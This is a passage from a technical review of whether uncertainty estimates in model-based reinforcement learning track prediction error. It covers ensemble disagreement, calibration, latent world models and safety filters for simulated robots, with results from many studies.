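| KL divergence, one member against the rest | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

The ensemble standard deviation was best or tied for best in every column, though its lead over the penalties of MOPO and MOReL was modest. The KL divergence barely tracked the error anywhere. The variance of log probabilities did little better, except on the hopper's exploiting policies. Lu and colleagues suggest that the KL measure, which others designed for much smaller datasets, stops working with this much data.

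If uncertainty and error are related like two correlated Gaussian variables, a Spearman correlation of 0.82 means that the more uncertain of two randomly chosen predictions has the larger error about 81% of the time. At 0.61 this falls to about 72%, and guessing would give 50%. So on the half-cheetah, the best measure was noticeably worse at finding errors in the rollouts that matter most.

The uncertainty measure could do even worse in use. The exploiting policies were trained without an uncertainty penalty, so nothing in their training steered them away from uncertain states. Training with the penalty steers a policy toward states where the model is both too optimistic and confident, and the measure misses the errors there. Lu and colleagues didn't test policies trained this way.

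The Pearson correlations for the ensemble standard deviation were lower, from 0.52 to 0.64, so when the uncertainty doubles, the error does not reliably double. Adding members to the ensemble sometimes improved the ranking but weakened the Pearson correlation, and the best number of members depended on the robot, the recordings and the measure.

### Error and distance from the data

Errors along a single rollout came in spikes rather than growing steadily, and the model often returned to accurate predictions after a spike. Lu and colleagues therefore also tested how well each uncertainty measure picked out the largest errors. They then repeated the test, replacing error with the distance from each state-action pair to the nearest recorded pair.

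The ensemble standard deviation was better at identifying steps with large errors than steps with large distances. Steps in the top 10% by error had higher uncertainty than an ordinary step 90% of the time, compared with 79% for steps in the top 10% by distance. The gap narrowed to 3 percentage points for the top 1%, with 93% for error and 90% for distance.

In one hopper rollout, the prediction was badly wrong at a point where the state and action closely resembled the training data, and accurate at another where they were far from anything recorded.

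Frauenknecht and colleagues describe a simpler relationship. They argue that epistemic uncertainty is a good indicator of error if the model has enough capacity, and they give an example where both rise away from the training data. The two accounts are compatible. Across 30,000 of Lu and colleagues' simulated rollouts, the median error and the median distance both increased with the number of steps for nearly every set of recordings. The general trend is as Frauenknecht and colleagues describe, but it is a poor guide to any single prediction.

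These results are evidence against the rule that variance should always rise in an unexplored region. A model that has learned the right dynamics can be accurate there, as in the wind example.

Low uncertainty far from the data can also have a worse cause, feature collapse, in which a neural network gives very different inputs almost the same internal representation and so treats an unfamiliar state as a familiar one. Lu and colleagues mention this as a known weakness. Their averages can't distinguish it from good generalisation because they don't show how often confident predictions far from the data were correct.

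### The size of the uncertainty

An uncertainty measure can rank errors well and still be far too small. In MOPO, an engineer can compensate by increasing the weight $\lambda$, which hides the problem. When Lu and colleagues searched for the best settings on each set of recordings, the best weight for the ensemble standard deviation ranged from 0.99 for one set of walker recordings to 37.28 for one set of hopper recordings. Part of that range comes from differences in rewards and rollout lengths, but a weight tuned on one problem may still be useless on another.

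Researchers disagree about whether ensembles are calibrated, partly because they use the word differently. Lu and colleagues use "calibration" to mean correlation, which doesn't show whether the uncertainty is the right size. *UNIQ* (2026) describes the epistemic uncertainty of ensembles as well calibrated, but adds that its scale depends on the task and needs correcting. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a weaker claim, citing studies in which ensembles are better calibrated than the alternatives. It also concedes that ensemble estimates may not match the true dynamics away from the data.

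*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) says only that error away from the data is typically highly correlated with epistemic uncertainty, which broadly fits Lu and colleagues' results. However, *Conservative Bayesian Model-Based Value Expansion for Offline Policy Optimization* (Jeong, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that a method called COMBO was designed to avoid model uncertainty because it is hard to calibrate. Jeong and colleagues still use ensemble variance.

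One remedy is to correct the forecasts after training. In *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019) keep some transitions out of training and record where each true outcome falls in the model's forecast. They then fit a function $R$ that converts stated probabilities into observed frequencies. Suppose a quarter of the outcomes fall below the forecast's 10th percentile and another quarter fall above its 90th. The model's 80% intervals then contain only half the outcomes. $R$ maps 0.1 to 0.25 and 0.9 to 0.75, which widens the forecasts. If the errors are Gaussian, this multiplies every standard deviation by about 1.9.

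Malik and colleagues added this step to an ensemble from Chua and colleagues and refitted $R$ after every trial. On the half-cheetah, the agent came close to the best achievable return after about 180,000 steps, half as many as the leading method needed. On the other two control tasks, the recalibrated ensemble did at least as well as the original. In a simulation of ordering perishable goods for a supermarket, recalibration reduced the total of wasted stock and unmet demand from 20,506 units to 16,793. The recalibrated agent ordered more, which increased waste but cut shortages by almost half.

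Because $R$ mostly stretches the forecasts without reordering them, these gains suggest that the size of the uncertainty matters as well as its ranking. On the cart-pole, however, the recalibrated model's predictions were also more accurate, which may explain part of the gain there. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that an uncalibrated model may work just as well if it ranks the agent's actions correctly.

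They also prove that, with finitely many states and actions, a calibrated model gives the correct value for a policy. The model must be calibrated over the states that this policy visits, and a new policy may visit others. Refitting the model after each trial helps, but an offline agent can't do that.

Recalibration can also hide errors in a family of tasks. In the earlier example of light and heavy cubes, the intervals had the right coverage on average, so $R$ would leave them unchanged even though they were far too narrow for the heavy cubes.

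### Coverage on a four-legged robot

Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, compared uncertainty with error in both ranking and size for a published model of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The model's uncertainty is the disagreement among five networks, and its developers use it as a penalty, as MOPO does. The test data were ten 20-second recordings of the robot's joints and body.

Disagreement ranked the errors very well, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90 over forecasts of up to 100 steps (two seconds). Errors usually grow during a rollout, so the step count alone would also correlate with error, but disagreement did clearly better. The 0.90 isn't comparable with Lu and colleagues' correlations, which are for single-step errors.

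The predicted standard deviations were much too small. An interval of one standard deviation either side of a Gaussian forecast should contain 68% of outcomes, but these intervals contained 16% after one step and 4.6% after 100. To reach 68%, the standard deviation would have to be 6.6 times as large at one step and 31 times as large at 100. A single weight $\lambda$ can correct for the factor of 6.6, and that may be enough for a penalty that accounts for errors one step at a time. No single weight can correct for both factors, so a planner that needs intervals for a whole rollout can't rely on these.

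Singh traced the shortfall in the spread to several causes. One is that the five networks share 89% of their parameters, so an error in the shared part doesn't make their predictions differ. Training three to five networks separately brought the spread closer to the error, but the spread was still too small.

The rollouts also feed the average prediction back to all five networks at every step. In the earlier example of a ten-step rollout with five members, the final variance would then be about 1.2 instead of 116. When each of the robot's networks was instead fed its own predictions, coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%.

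The predicted noise had failed as well, because of the training loss. The code draws a sample from the predicted Gaussian and penalises its squared distance from the true outcome $y$. On average this equals

$$(\mu-y)^2+\sigma^2$$

which is smallest when $\sigma$ is zero, whatever the error. The usual loss for a probabilistic ensemble has a term that prevents this. In the published model, the predicted noise was 1,827 times smaller than the one-step error. The model's developers don't use it as a penalty, but MOPO's estimate would have almost vanished here.

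Multiplying the disagreement by a separate factor for each forecast length corrected the coverage of one-standard-deviation intervals on the published model. Two-standard-deviation intervals still contained only 84% of outcomes at 100 steps, instead of 95%, because very large errors were more common than under a Gaussian distribution. The correction gave mixed results on models that Singh trained and tested on unseen recordings. The study covers one robot with one gait and included no policy training, so it doesn't show how much harm the narrow intervals do in practice.

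### Regions that only other tasks have visited

None of these experiments compares uncertainty with error in a region that only other tasks have visited. The closest is MOPO's test of new goals, which changes the reward but not the dynamics. From recordings of a four-legged ant running straight ahead, MOPO learned to run at angles of 30 and 45 degrees, but failed at 60 and 90. These results are returns, so they don't show whether the model was uncertain where it was wrong. For regions visited only by other tasks, Killian and colleagues report only variances, and Chai and colleagues report only errors for their robot arm.

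Lu and colleagues' correlations can't fill this gap, because each of their models was trained on only one task. In a plain ensemble trained on pooled red and blue recordings, variance could correlate strongly with error on average and still be low where the ensemble is wrong about a red agent in states that only the blue task visited. Lu and colleagues' replay procedure could test for this with one change. An engineer would take those states, set the simulator's hidden parameters to red, advance it by one step, and compare the joint model's error with its variance for red.

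## Does the uncertainty track error when the model learns its own states?

Lu and colleagues' replay test needs measured states, which an agent doesn't have if it sees the robot only through a camera. Such an agent usually uses a latent world model, which learns its own state representation from the images and makes its predictions there. No simulator can load these learned states, so researchers need another way to compare the model's uncertainty with its error.

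### Predicting in a learned representation

The recurrent state-space model (RSSM) is a common design and the basis of Dreamer, a series of agents that learn from images. At each step, an RSSM can compute its latent state, typically a few hundred numbers, in two ways. An encoder combines the previous latent state and action with the new camera image, while a transition model uses only the previous latent state and action. Decoders turn the latent state into a predicted image and reward. Training penalises errors in these predictions and any gap between the encoder's state and the transition model's. A rollout has no new images, so it can use only the transition model.

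Researchers usually estimate epistemic uncertainty by training a small ensemble to predict the next latent state and measuring how much its members disagree. But the members learn from the encoder's output, not from physical measurements, so they can agree on how one latent state leads to the next and still be wrong about the physics.

The units of the latent state are also arbitrary. If an encoder multiplied every latent number by ten and the decoders divided by ten, the predicted images would not change, but the variance among the ensemble's predictions would be 100 times as large. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) points out that, for this reason, latent errors aren't comparable between models, and it converts predictions into physical units before measuring their error. An uncertainty threshold tuned on one latent world model may likewise be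 useless on another.

Rollouts add a more serious problem, because the uncertainty can fall while the error grows. Suppose the latent state is a single number, the familiar states lie near 0, and the ensemble's standard deviation is a tenth of the distance from 0. The real system moves 10% further from 0 at every step, but the learned transition model halves the number instead. Starting from 4, the real system reaches about 6.4 after five steps, while the rollout reaches about 0.1. The error has grown from 0 to 6.3, and the standard deviation has fallen from 0.4 to about 0.01. The low standard deviation correctly reflects that the predicted state is close to familiar ones, but the real system is not in that state.

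### Falling uncertainty and growing error

*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in RSSMs. Frauenknecht had earlier argued that epistemic uncertainty is a good indicator of error when the model predicts measured states, and this study tested whether the same is true for latent states.

Berger and colleagues trained five models on each of four simulated control tasks, a cart-pole, a cheetah, a hopper and a walker. Each model had an ensemble of five networks. They chose ten familiar starting states for each model, where the ensemble disagreed least, and ten unfamiliar ones, where it disagreed most. They then generated ten rollouts of 50 steps from each starting state, with the trained policy choosing its actions from the imagined states.

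To measure error in physical terms, they trained an extra decoder that converts latent states into body positions. They then ran the same actions in the simulator from the matching physical state and compared the simulator's positions with the decoded ones. Adding the decoder had almost no effect on how well the agents performed.

The disagreement stayed low throughout from familiar starts. From unfamiliar starts, it began high but soon fell to the same level. The physical error accumulated in both cases. When the model received each new image before making its next prediction, the error stayed small from familiar starts and shrank from unfamiliar ones, so the decoder is unlikely to be the main source of the growing error.

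Berger and colleagues started from the most uncertain states they could find, so almost any later state would be less uncertain and some fall in disagreement was inevitable. That doesn't explain why the error kept growing. Their choice of starts also left out unfamiliar states where the ensemble's members agreed from the beginning. Disagreement might track error less well if the test included them.

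In rollouts from 1,000 random starts per model, the models also predicted systematically higher rewards than the simulator gave for the same actions. Their reward predictions were accurate when they received a new image at every step. A policy trained in rollouts without new images gets credit for rewards it will not receive. For example, if a cheetah has tipped over but the imagined state drifts back to a normal stride, the policy will choose actions for running and the model will predict the reward for running.

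Berger and colleagues attribute these results to an attractor, a region that rollouts drift towards from many different starting points. On their account, the transition model tends to move unfamiliar latent states towards ones common in the training data, where the ensemble members agree. If the agent performed well in much of that data, these states also have high rewards.

The direct evidence for the attractor comes from plots. Berger and colleagues reduced the latent states to two dimensions, drew arrows showing the average movement in one step, and added individual rollouts. An RSSM rollout from an unfamiliar start joined the main flow of arrows, but a rollout from Infoprop's ensemble, which predicts the measured states of a half-cheetah, became unstable. Berger and colleagues call this analysis qualitative and describe its results as observations, not definitive findings.

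That caution is justified because the plots show only two dimensions, which can hide large differences in the others, and only rollouts chosen for their extreme uncertainty from the best-performing model for each task. The two models also learned different versions of the cheetah task by different training methods, so learned states may not be the only reason for the contrast. However, the measured gap between uncertainty and physical error remains even if the attractor account is wrong.

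Berger and colleagues suspect the cause is that RSSMs learn their latent states with a variational autoencoder, which compresses each image into a probability distribution over a short code. They did not test this. If they are right, engineers would have to change the latent model itself, not just improve the uncertainty estimate.

### When the model loses the detail that matters

A rollout can look plausible but lose information that a planner needs. Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, studied an RSSM for a simulated car. They trained a classifier to detect obstacles from the latent state and scored it from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect). It scored 0.85 with the current camera image, 0.79 after one imagined step and 0.71 after fifteen.

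Disagreement among the five networks did not reveal this loss. If the model tends to forget obstacles, its predictions should be worse on roads that have them, so a useful uncertainty estimate would be higher there. But when disagreement was used to detect obstacles, it scored 0.52 after one step and 0.51 after fifteen. Kwon and colleagues conclude that all five networks forget the obstacle in the same way. When the planner did not get obstacle coordinates from the simulator, the car avoided none of the obstacles.

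The study covers only one trained model. The classifier learned from latent states that included the current image, so its decline on imagined states could come partly from their different form rather than from lost information. The near-chance scores for disagreement don't depend on the classifier.

Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, found a related failure in LeWorldModel, which learns to predict video without a reward signal. Vakalis gave a simulated cheetah and the model the same short bursts of action, then compared the effects on torso speed five steps later. In all three trained models, the predicted change in the whole latent state pointed in nearly the same direction as the real change. But the part that encoded torso speed was almost at right angles to the real effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large, so predicting no effect would have been more accurate.

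An error measure that covers the whole latent state could miss this failure, and so could a measure of disagreement if most of the latent numbers describe something else. Not every model failed this way. Five models from another family, PreJEPA, predicted effects that were much too weak, but they weren't clearly worse than predicting no effect.

### How well disagreement ranks the errors

Vakalis also tested whether disagreement ranks errors correctly. The five PreJEPA models share a fixed image encoder, so their predictions lie in the same latent space. When the actions resembled those of the task's policy, the Spearman correlation between disagreement and latent error was 0.678. With random actions it was 0.027, indistinguishable from zero. If we convert these correlations as we did for Lu and colleagues' results, the more uncertain of two predictions has the larger error about 74% of the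 time with policy-like actions and 51% with random ones.

A follow-up test moved the starting states and the actions separately further from those of the policy. The correlation between disagreement and error weakened in both cases. For this family of models, disagreement is least useful far from the policy's own states and actions, which is also where a warning is most important for planning.

One natural correction adds a score for distance from the training data, so that uncertainty rises in unfamiliar regions even when the models agree. Vakalis gave the two scores equal weight, which improved the overall correlation on PreJEPA by 0.024. Vakalis then applied the rule unchanged to three new models from each of two other families, LeWorldModel and TD-MPC2. TD-MPC2 models learn from the task's rewards. The table gives the Spearman correlations with error.

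| Model family | Disagreement alone | Disagreement and distance | Distance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 0.776 | 0.756 | 0.521 |
| LeWorldModel | 0.417 | 0.388 | 0.140 |

Adding distance made the ranking slightly but reliably worse in both families. The chance of ranking two predictions correctly fell by about one percentage point, from 79% to 78% for TD-MPC2 and from 64% to 63% for LeWorldModel. The same rule had helped another family, but it did not help these two. Other ways of using distance might do better, since Vakalis tested only this rule on one task.

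Distance from the training data still gives some indication of error. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* reports that prediction and planning were substantially worse where training data were sparse. This matches the broad trend that Lu and colleagues found for measured states.

### Reconciling the two studies

Berger and colleagues followed uncertainty through rollouts of 50 steps, while Vakalis ranked predictions made five steps ahead. Suppose four predictions have errors of 1, 2, 3 and 4 after five steps, with uncertainties of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. After 50 steps, the errors are 11, 12, 13 and 14, with uncertainties of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. The Spearman correlation between uncertainty and error is 1 at each of these two steps, but −0.52 over all eight predictions. Disagreement can therefore rank short predictions by error well and still be a poor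 guide to when a long rollout has gone wrong.

Vakalis's results are evidence against a general claim that disagreement fails in latent space. The tests on TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel included starting states and actions both near to and far from the policy's own, and disagreement stayed informative overall. This may be partly because error and disagreement both rise as conditions become less familiar, which can produce a high correlation across conditions even if disagreement ranks errors poorly within each one. The PreJEPA result with random actions comes from a single kind of condition, so this effect can't improve it.

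Vakalis's evidence for an attractor is mixed. PreJEPA's imagined outcomes were closer together than the real ones, and they moved towards the training data and away from the true trajectories. But the full test that Vakalis specified in advance did not establish an attractor, and Vakalis does not use Berger and colleagues' account to explain the results. PreJEPA also isn't an RSSM, so these results neither confirm nor refute the account for the models Berger and colleagues studied.

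### Filtering and weighting imagined rollouts

The best argument for using disagreement in latent models is that agents trained with it perform better. *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adds an ensemble of five networks to DreamerV3, a recent version of Dreamer. The agent gets a bonus for exploring states where the networks disagree, and it discards an imagined rollout as unreliable if at least a quarter of the steps are risky. A step counts as risky if its disagreement is more than two standard deviations above the average for that step of a rollout.

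On a simulated highway, the agent's average reward was 476, compared with 375 for DreamerV3 and 413 for the best competing method. On six robot control tasks, the agent averaged 608, DreamerV3 457, and the best competing method 542. Liu and colleagues chose these six tasks because DreamerV3 does much worse on them when it learns from images than from measured states. The bonus and the filter both contributed to the agent's scores, but on the highway the agent beat DreamerV3 even with the filter alone.

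Liu and colleagues found that disagreement rose steadily with rollout length in all four of their task sets, whereas Berger and colleagues found that it fell or stayed low. Several differences could explain this. Liu and colleagues' ensemble predicts the encoding of the next image, while Berger and colleagues' predicts part of the RSSM's own state. The exploration bonus also pushes imagined rollouts toward states with high disagreement. Neither study tested these explanations.

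Liu and colleagues also did not measure how closely disagreement follows error, or run a separate test under unfamiliar conditions. Their filter could miss the pattern that Berger and colleagues describe. In a 15-step rollout, it discards nothing until four steps are risky. If disagreement is high for the first three steps and then returns to normal, the agent will learn from the whole rollout, including the last twelve steps, which may be physically wrong.

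Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, address this by making each step inherit the doubt of the steps before it. They found that common measures, including the entropy of the forecast and disagreement, could fail to respond to unfamiliar inputs or even signal more confidence as predictions got worse. Their method, LucidWM, works with models whose latent states consist of categories. It reads the transition model's outputs as amounts of evidence for each category and defines doubt as

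$$u=\frac{W}{W+S}$$

where $S$ is the total evidence and $W$ is a constant. With $W=2$, a total of 198 gives a doubt of 0.01, and a total of 2 gives 0.5. Training includes a penalty that pushes the evidence towards zero, so it should remain high only for combinations of state and action that the agent has experienced. A forecast can then strongly favour one category and still have little evidence behind it.

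The agent's trust in a step is one minus the doubt, rescaled so that the minimum doubt of 0.01 gives a trust of 1. The agent multiplies trust across the steps of a rollout, so three steps with a doubt of 0.5 reduce it to about 0.13, and no later step can raise it. A rollout that starts in an unfamiliar region therefore stays less trusted even if it drifts back to familiar states. But if a rollout starts in familiar states and the doubt stays at its minimum, trust remains at 1 however much physical error accumulates.

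Wen and colleagues did test unfamiliar conditions, by changing the environment and by corrupting the agent's actions. In one experiment, LucidWM raised an alarm before each of 20 falls, while the entropy of the forecast gave no warning of any. In a navigation task, acting on its trust estimate cut the number of steps to the goal from 362 to 190. These small tests are promising and suggest that an estimate trained on the model's experience can detect things that the spread of its predictions misses.

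### Training the uncertainty directly

*Learning to Be Uncertain* (Wan, Gan and Zhan, 2026) instead builds the expected growth of uncertainty into training. An ensemble trains on videos with no record of the actions taken. It predicts frames at random distances into the future, and the loss encourages the predictive variance to grow with that distance. After further training for control, the model significantly outperformed leading methods on three sets of simulated tasks. The abstract reports no comparison of variance with error and no test under unfamiliar conditions.

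Variance that grows with time would correct the most obvious fault in Berger and colleagues' rollouts, but it wouldn't by itself identify which rollouts are wrong. If the variance depended only on the number of steps, it could be right on average at every step and still be the same for good and bad predictions at that step.

In *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025) instead train a network to estimate a video model's accuracy. The video model predicts what a robot's camera will see after a sequence of actions. For each small part of the latent video, the second network gives a probability $q$ that the error is below a chosen limit. One version of the method trains this network with the Brier score, $(q-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the error was below the limit and 0 otherwise.

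This is a proper scoring rule, so the network gets the best average score by giving the true probability. If 70% of similar predictions are accurate, an answer of 0.7 has an average penalty of 0.21, while an answer of 1 has an average penalty of 0.30. Unlike ensemble disagreement, this estimate is trained directly on the difference between predicted and real videos.

Mei and colleagues tested the method on Bridge and DROID, two large collections of recordings from real robot arms. On DROID, the network's confidence differed from its observed accuracy by an average of about 7 percentage points. Its confidence was much less useful for ranking errors. Confidence should fall as error rises, but the correlation between them was only −0.15 on DROID, and −0.17 or −0.37 on Bridge, depending on the version of the method. Most parts of the videos had very small errors, so the network could be well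 calibrated by being confident about nearly all of them, even while ranking errors poorly.

Mei and colleagues also generated several videos from the same model and used the variance among them as an uncertainty estimate. The variance had a correlation of 0.42 with error, compared with −0.36 for the trained confidence, so the simpler measure ranked errors slightly better. However, it takes far more computation and gives a spread rather than a probability of being accurate.

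The variance among generated videos also depends on whether the model represents chance correctly. *CaliBench* (Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading video models on nine scenes with known odds, such as dice and roulette, using 32 videos per scene from each model. Most combinations of model and scene were significantly miscalibrated, typically because the videos showed too few of the possible outcomes. Every die roll generated by Veo 3.1 had the same result. Similar videos are therefore weak evidence that a prediction is right. These tests concern aleatoric uncertainty, so they don't measure whether a model's uncertainty reflects the limits of its training.

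Of the three methods (disagreement, growing variance and trained confidence), Mei and colleagues' has been tested most directly under unfamiliar conditions. They recorded 50 movements of a real robot arm, ten for each of five changes: new backgrounds, lighting, clutter, target objects and gripper attachments. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 10 percentage points, and the method marked many of the visible mistakes as uncertain. They caution that its theoretical guarantee covers only conditions like those in training.

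The attachments, which included a towel and soft toys, changed how the gripper looked but were light enough to barely affect its motion. A new task in a family of robot arms can change the motion without changing how anything looks. A 2-kilogram cube may look exactly like a 0.1-kilogram one, so a video model that is properly uncertain about strange lighting could still be confident, and wrong, about how the arm will move when it lifts the cube.

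## What joint uncertainty changes about acting safely

A robot arm that misjudges the mass of a cube makes the same mistake at every step, so an unknown task parameter can be far more dangerous than noise of the same size. Suppose an agent tries to move in a straight line for 50 steps while an unknown drift pushes it sideways. The drift has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 units per step, and there is a wall 3 units away on one side. If the drift is fixed within each task, the sideways displacement after 50 steps has a standard deviation of $50\times0.1=5$, and the agent ends up past the wall in about 27% of tasks. If the drift is redrawn at every step, most of the pushes cancel out, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{50}\times0.1\approx0.71$, and the agent ends up past the wall in about 1 in 90,000 tasks. Counting agents that cross and then drift back would at most double that.

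The two cases give identical one-step forecasts, so neither a one-step safety check nor a calibration test on single transitions pooled across tasks can distinguish them. A planner can distinguish them only if it holds the drift constant within each simulated rollout.

A fixed drift also makes failures repeat. An agent that hits the wall will hit it again if it tries the same plan in the same task. A failure rate of 27% across many tasks could therefore mean that every attempt has a 27% chance of failing, or that 27% of the robots or patients fail every time.

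Because the drift is fixed, the agent can measure it. If each step also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, then after eight steps the agent knows the drift to within a standard deviation of 0.033, and the chance that it has already passed the wall is about 1 in 5,000. If it then returns to its line and subtracts the estimated drift from its later moves, its chance of ending past the wall after another 50 steps is about 5%, compared with 28% without the measurement. Updating the estimate along the way would lower this risk further.

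Steering helps even without an estimate of the drift. If an agent corrects a fifth of its displacement at every step, its offset settles to a standard deviation of 0.5 when the drift is fixed and 0.17 when it is redrawn. The standard deviation is still three times as large with fixed drift, but the wall is now six of those standard deviations away.

### Separate weights for ignorance and noise

Depeweg and colleagues designed a criterion that lets an engineer choose how strongly a policy should avoid each kind of uncertainty. If $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$ and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, the policy minimises

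$$J=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big]+\sum_t\sqrt{\beta^2\operatorname{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb E[c_t\mid\theta]\big)+\gamma^2\,\mathbb E_\theta\big[\operatorname{Var}(c_t\mid\theta)\big]}$$

Here $\beta$ sets the penalty for epistemic risk, and $\gamma$, which is not a discount factor, sets the penalty for aleatoric risk. Setting both to zero gives a policy that ignores risk, and setting them equal gives the traditional penalty on total variation.

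To estimate the two parts, the method draws 50 sets of network weights and simulates 25 rollouts with each, keeping the weights fixed throughout a rollout. The variance between the 50 group averages measures epistemic risk, and the average variance within the groups measures aleatoric risk. The epistemic estimate is slightly too high because a twenty-fifth of the noise variance remains in each group average. If the weights determine the drift in the wall example, the epistemic standard deviation at step 50 is 5, which is correct. If the drift is instead a latent input, the model redraws it at every step, and the result is an aleatoric standard deviation of 0.71.

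Depeweg and colleagues add up the risks of individual steps because low risk at every step guarantees low risk for the total, but not the reverse. Adding them up overstates how much independent noise contributes to the total risk. Suppose the cost of each of 100 steps has a standard deviation of 1. The total cost then has a standard deviation of 100 if the cause is a persistent error, but only 10 if it is independent noise. With equal weights, the penalty is 100 in both cases, so an engineer who cares about the total cost has good reason to set $\gamma$ below $\beta$.

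The epistemic variance also estimates model bias, the sum over steps of the squared gap between the model's expected cost and the true expected cost. The expected bias equals the epistemic variance if the true weights are drawn at random from the model's posterior. If the posterior is too narrow, the policy will incur more bias than the engineer intended.

The first experiment used the industrial benchmark, a simulator with properties typical of industrial plants. The 30,000 recorded transitions came from a policy that mostly kept two of the three control settings between 40 and 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, so the model had to extrapolate over most of their range. A policy that ignored risk had high model bias and high real cost. In one example, its predicted and real costs began to diverge after about 20 of 100 steps. With $\beta=4$ and $\gamma=0$, the two stayed close and the real cost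 was lower. Raising $\beta$ reduced the bias, but stronger caution also raised the average cost. Penalising epistemic risk alone gave the best trade-offs, and adding a penalty for noise made performance worse.

The second experiment, on a wind-turbine simulator with about 5,000 recorded transitions, favoured the opposite setting for noise, with the best trade-offs at $\gamma=7.5$. Depeweg and colleagues explain that the noisy regions are where turbulence strongly affects the turbine's output, so avoiding noise also avoids high costs. The two results are a good argument for separate weights, since no single rule about noise would have suited both machines.

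A simpler baseline used a network without uncertainty estimates and penalised the distance from each simulated state to the nearest cluster of training data. On the industrial benchmark, increasing this penalty also reduced model bias, but at a higher cost than with the BNN. Distance from the data is therefore a usable warning on that benchmark, though a weaker one than epistemic risk.

Each experiment involved only one system, so neither included uncertainty about the task. An engineer could use the three-way split of variance to add a third weight for it, but the criterion would still evaluate policies that respond only to the current state. It would therefore penalize task uncertainty at step 100 as if the agent had learned nothing in the first 99 steps.

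### Confidence bounds from Gaussian processes

A penalty discourages risky actions but does not rule them out. Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, use the variance of a GP to decide which states an agent may enter at all. Their method relies on a bound of the form

$$|f(x)-\mu_n(x)|\le b_n\,\sigma_n(x)$$

where $f$ is the true dynamics, $x$ is a state and action, and $\mu_n$ and $\sigma_n$ are the GP's mean and standard deviation after $n$ rounds of data. The multiplier $b_n$ is large enough for the bound to hold everywhere and in every round at once, with a chosen probability.

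The second ingredient is a Lyapunov function, which works like a measure of energy: if it falls at every step, the system must settle towards rest. Suppose the energy is the system's distance from rest and the multiplier on the standard deviation is 3. At distance 1, the GP predicts that the next distance will be 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The worst case is 0.95, so the energy is sure to fall. At distance 2, the prediction is 1.7 with a standard deviation of 0.15. The worst case is 2.15, so the system might move away from rest. The method certifies a region only if every state in it passes this test. The agent then gathers data where the GP is most uncertain within the certified region, which narrows the bounds nearby and lets the region grow. In simulation, the method trained a neural network policy to balance a pendulum without letting it fall.

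*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) extends the idea to multi-step plans. Its method surrounds each predicted state with an ellipsoid that should contain every possible outcome, and requires the plan to end where a known controller can keep the system safe.

This approach suits persistent errors because it allows the error to take its worst value at every step. Suppose the sideways drift lies within ±0.2, which is two standard deviations. After 50 steps, the worst-case region is ±10. If the drift is fixed, this is also two standard deviations of the total displacement. If the drift were independent noise at each step, two standard deviations would be ±1.4, and the region would be about seven times too wide.

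Safety depends on the bounds being valid. The theory sets the multiplier from an assumed limit on the true function's complexity under the chosen kernel, and data from the explored region can't verify that limit. For the GP that assumed a length scale of 3 when the true one was 1, a bound of three standard deviations at distance 2 should fail 0.3% of the time but would fail about 13%. With an assumed length scale of 10, it would fail about 60%.

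A wrong assumption about how tasks are related can be just as damaging. Suppose two tasks have a correlation of 0.9, but the engineer pools their data as if they were identical. After one precise observation from the other task, the GP gives a standard deviation of 0.10 for the new task, while the typical error is 0.46. A bound of three standard deviations would fail about half the time, in a region where the GP appears to have good data.

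### Filters that treat uncertain regions as failures

A safety filter checks each action that a policy proposes and replaces any that could lead to a failure. If the filter relies on a learned model, the model may predict an escape that does not exist. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows this with a simulated car that must stay out of a forbidden zone. The latent world model was trained without recordings of the car entering the zone. When it was used to simulate a plan that entered the zone, the predicted car jumped out to a safe place, as the attractor account of latent rollouts would suggest.

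Their method, UNISafe, therefore counts a highly uncertain transition as a failure. An ensemble predicts the next latent state, and the uncertainty is the epistemic part of an entropy split like that of Depeweg and colleagues. UNISafe measures it for each pair of latent state and action, because an unfamiliar action can lead to a predicted state that looks familiar. It then gives each latent state a safety value, which is the lowest safety margin the robot would meet if it acted as safely as it could, so a plan that crosses an uncertain region counts as unsafe even if its later states look familiar. This would address the false recovery of confidence that Berger and colleagues found, but not the errors that built up from familiar starts.

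UNISafe sets its uncertainty threshold by conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to choose a limit with a known error rate. For each held-out trajectory, the method finds a level that exceeds nearly all of the trajectory's uncertainties. With 99 trajectories and a permitted error rate of 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest of these levels. A new trajectory from the same source then has at least a 95% chance of staying almost entirely below the threshold. This guarantee limits false alarms on familiar data, but does not limit how often the filter misses a dangerous transition. Seo and colleagues state that they do not formally guarantee that no failures will occur.

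In the main simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Each filter was tested on 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe, using variance of the members' means | 54% | 18% | 28% |

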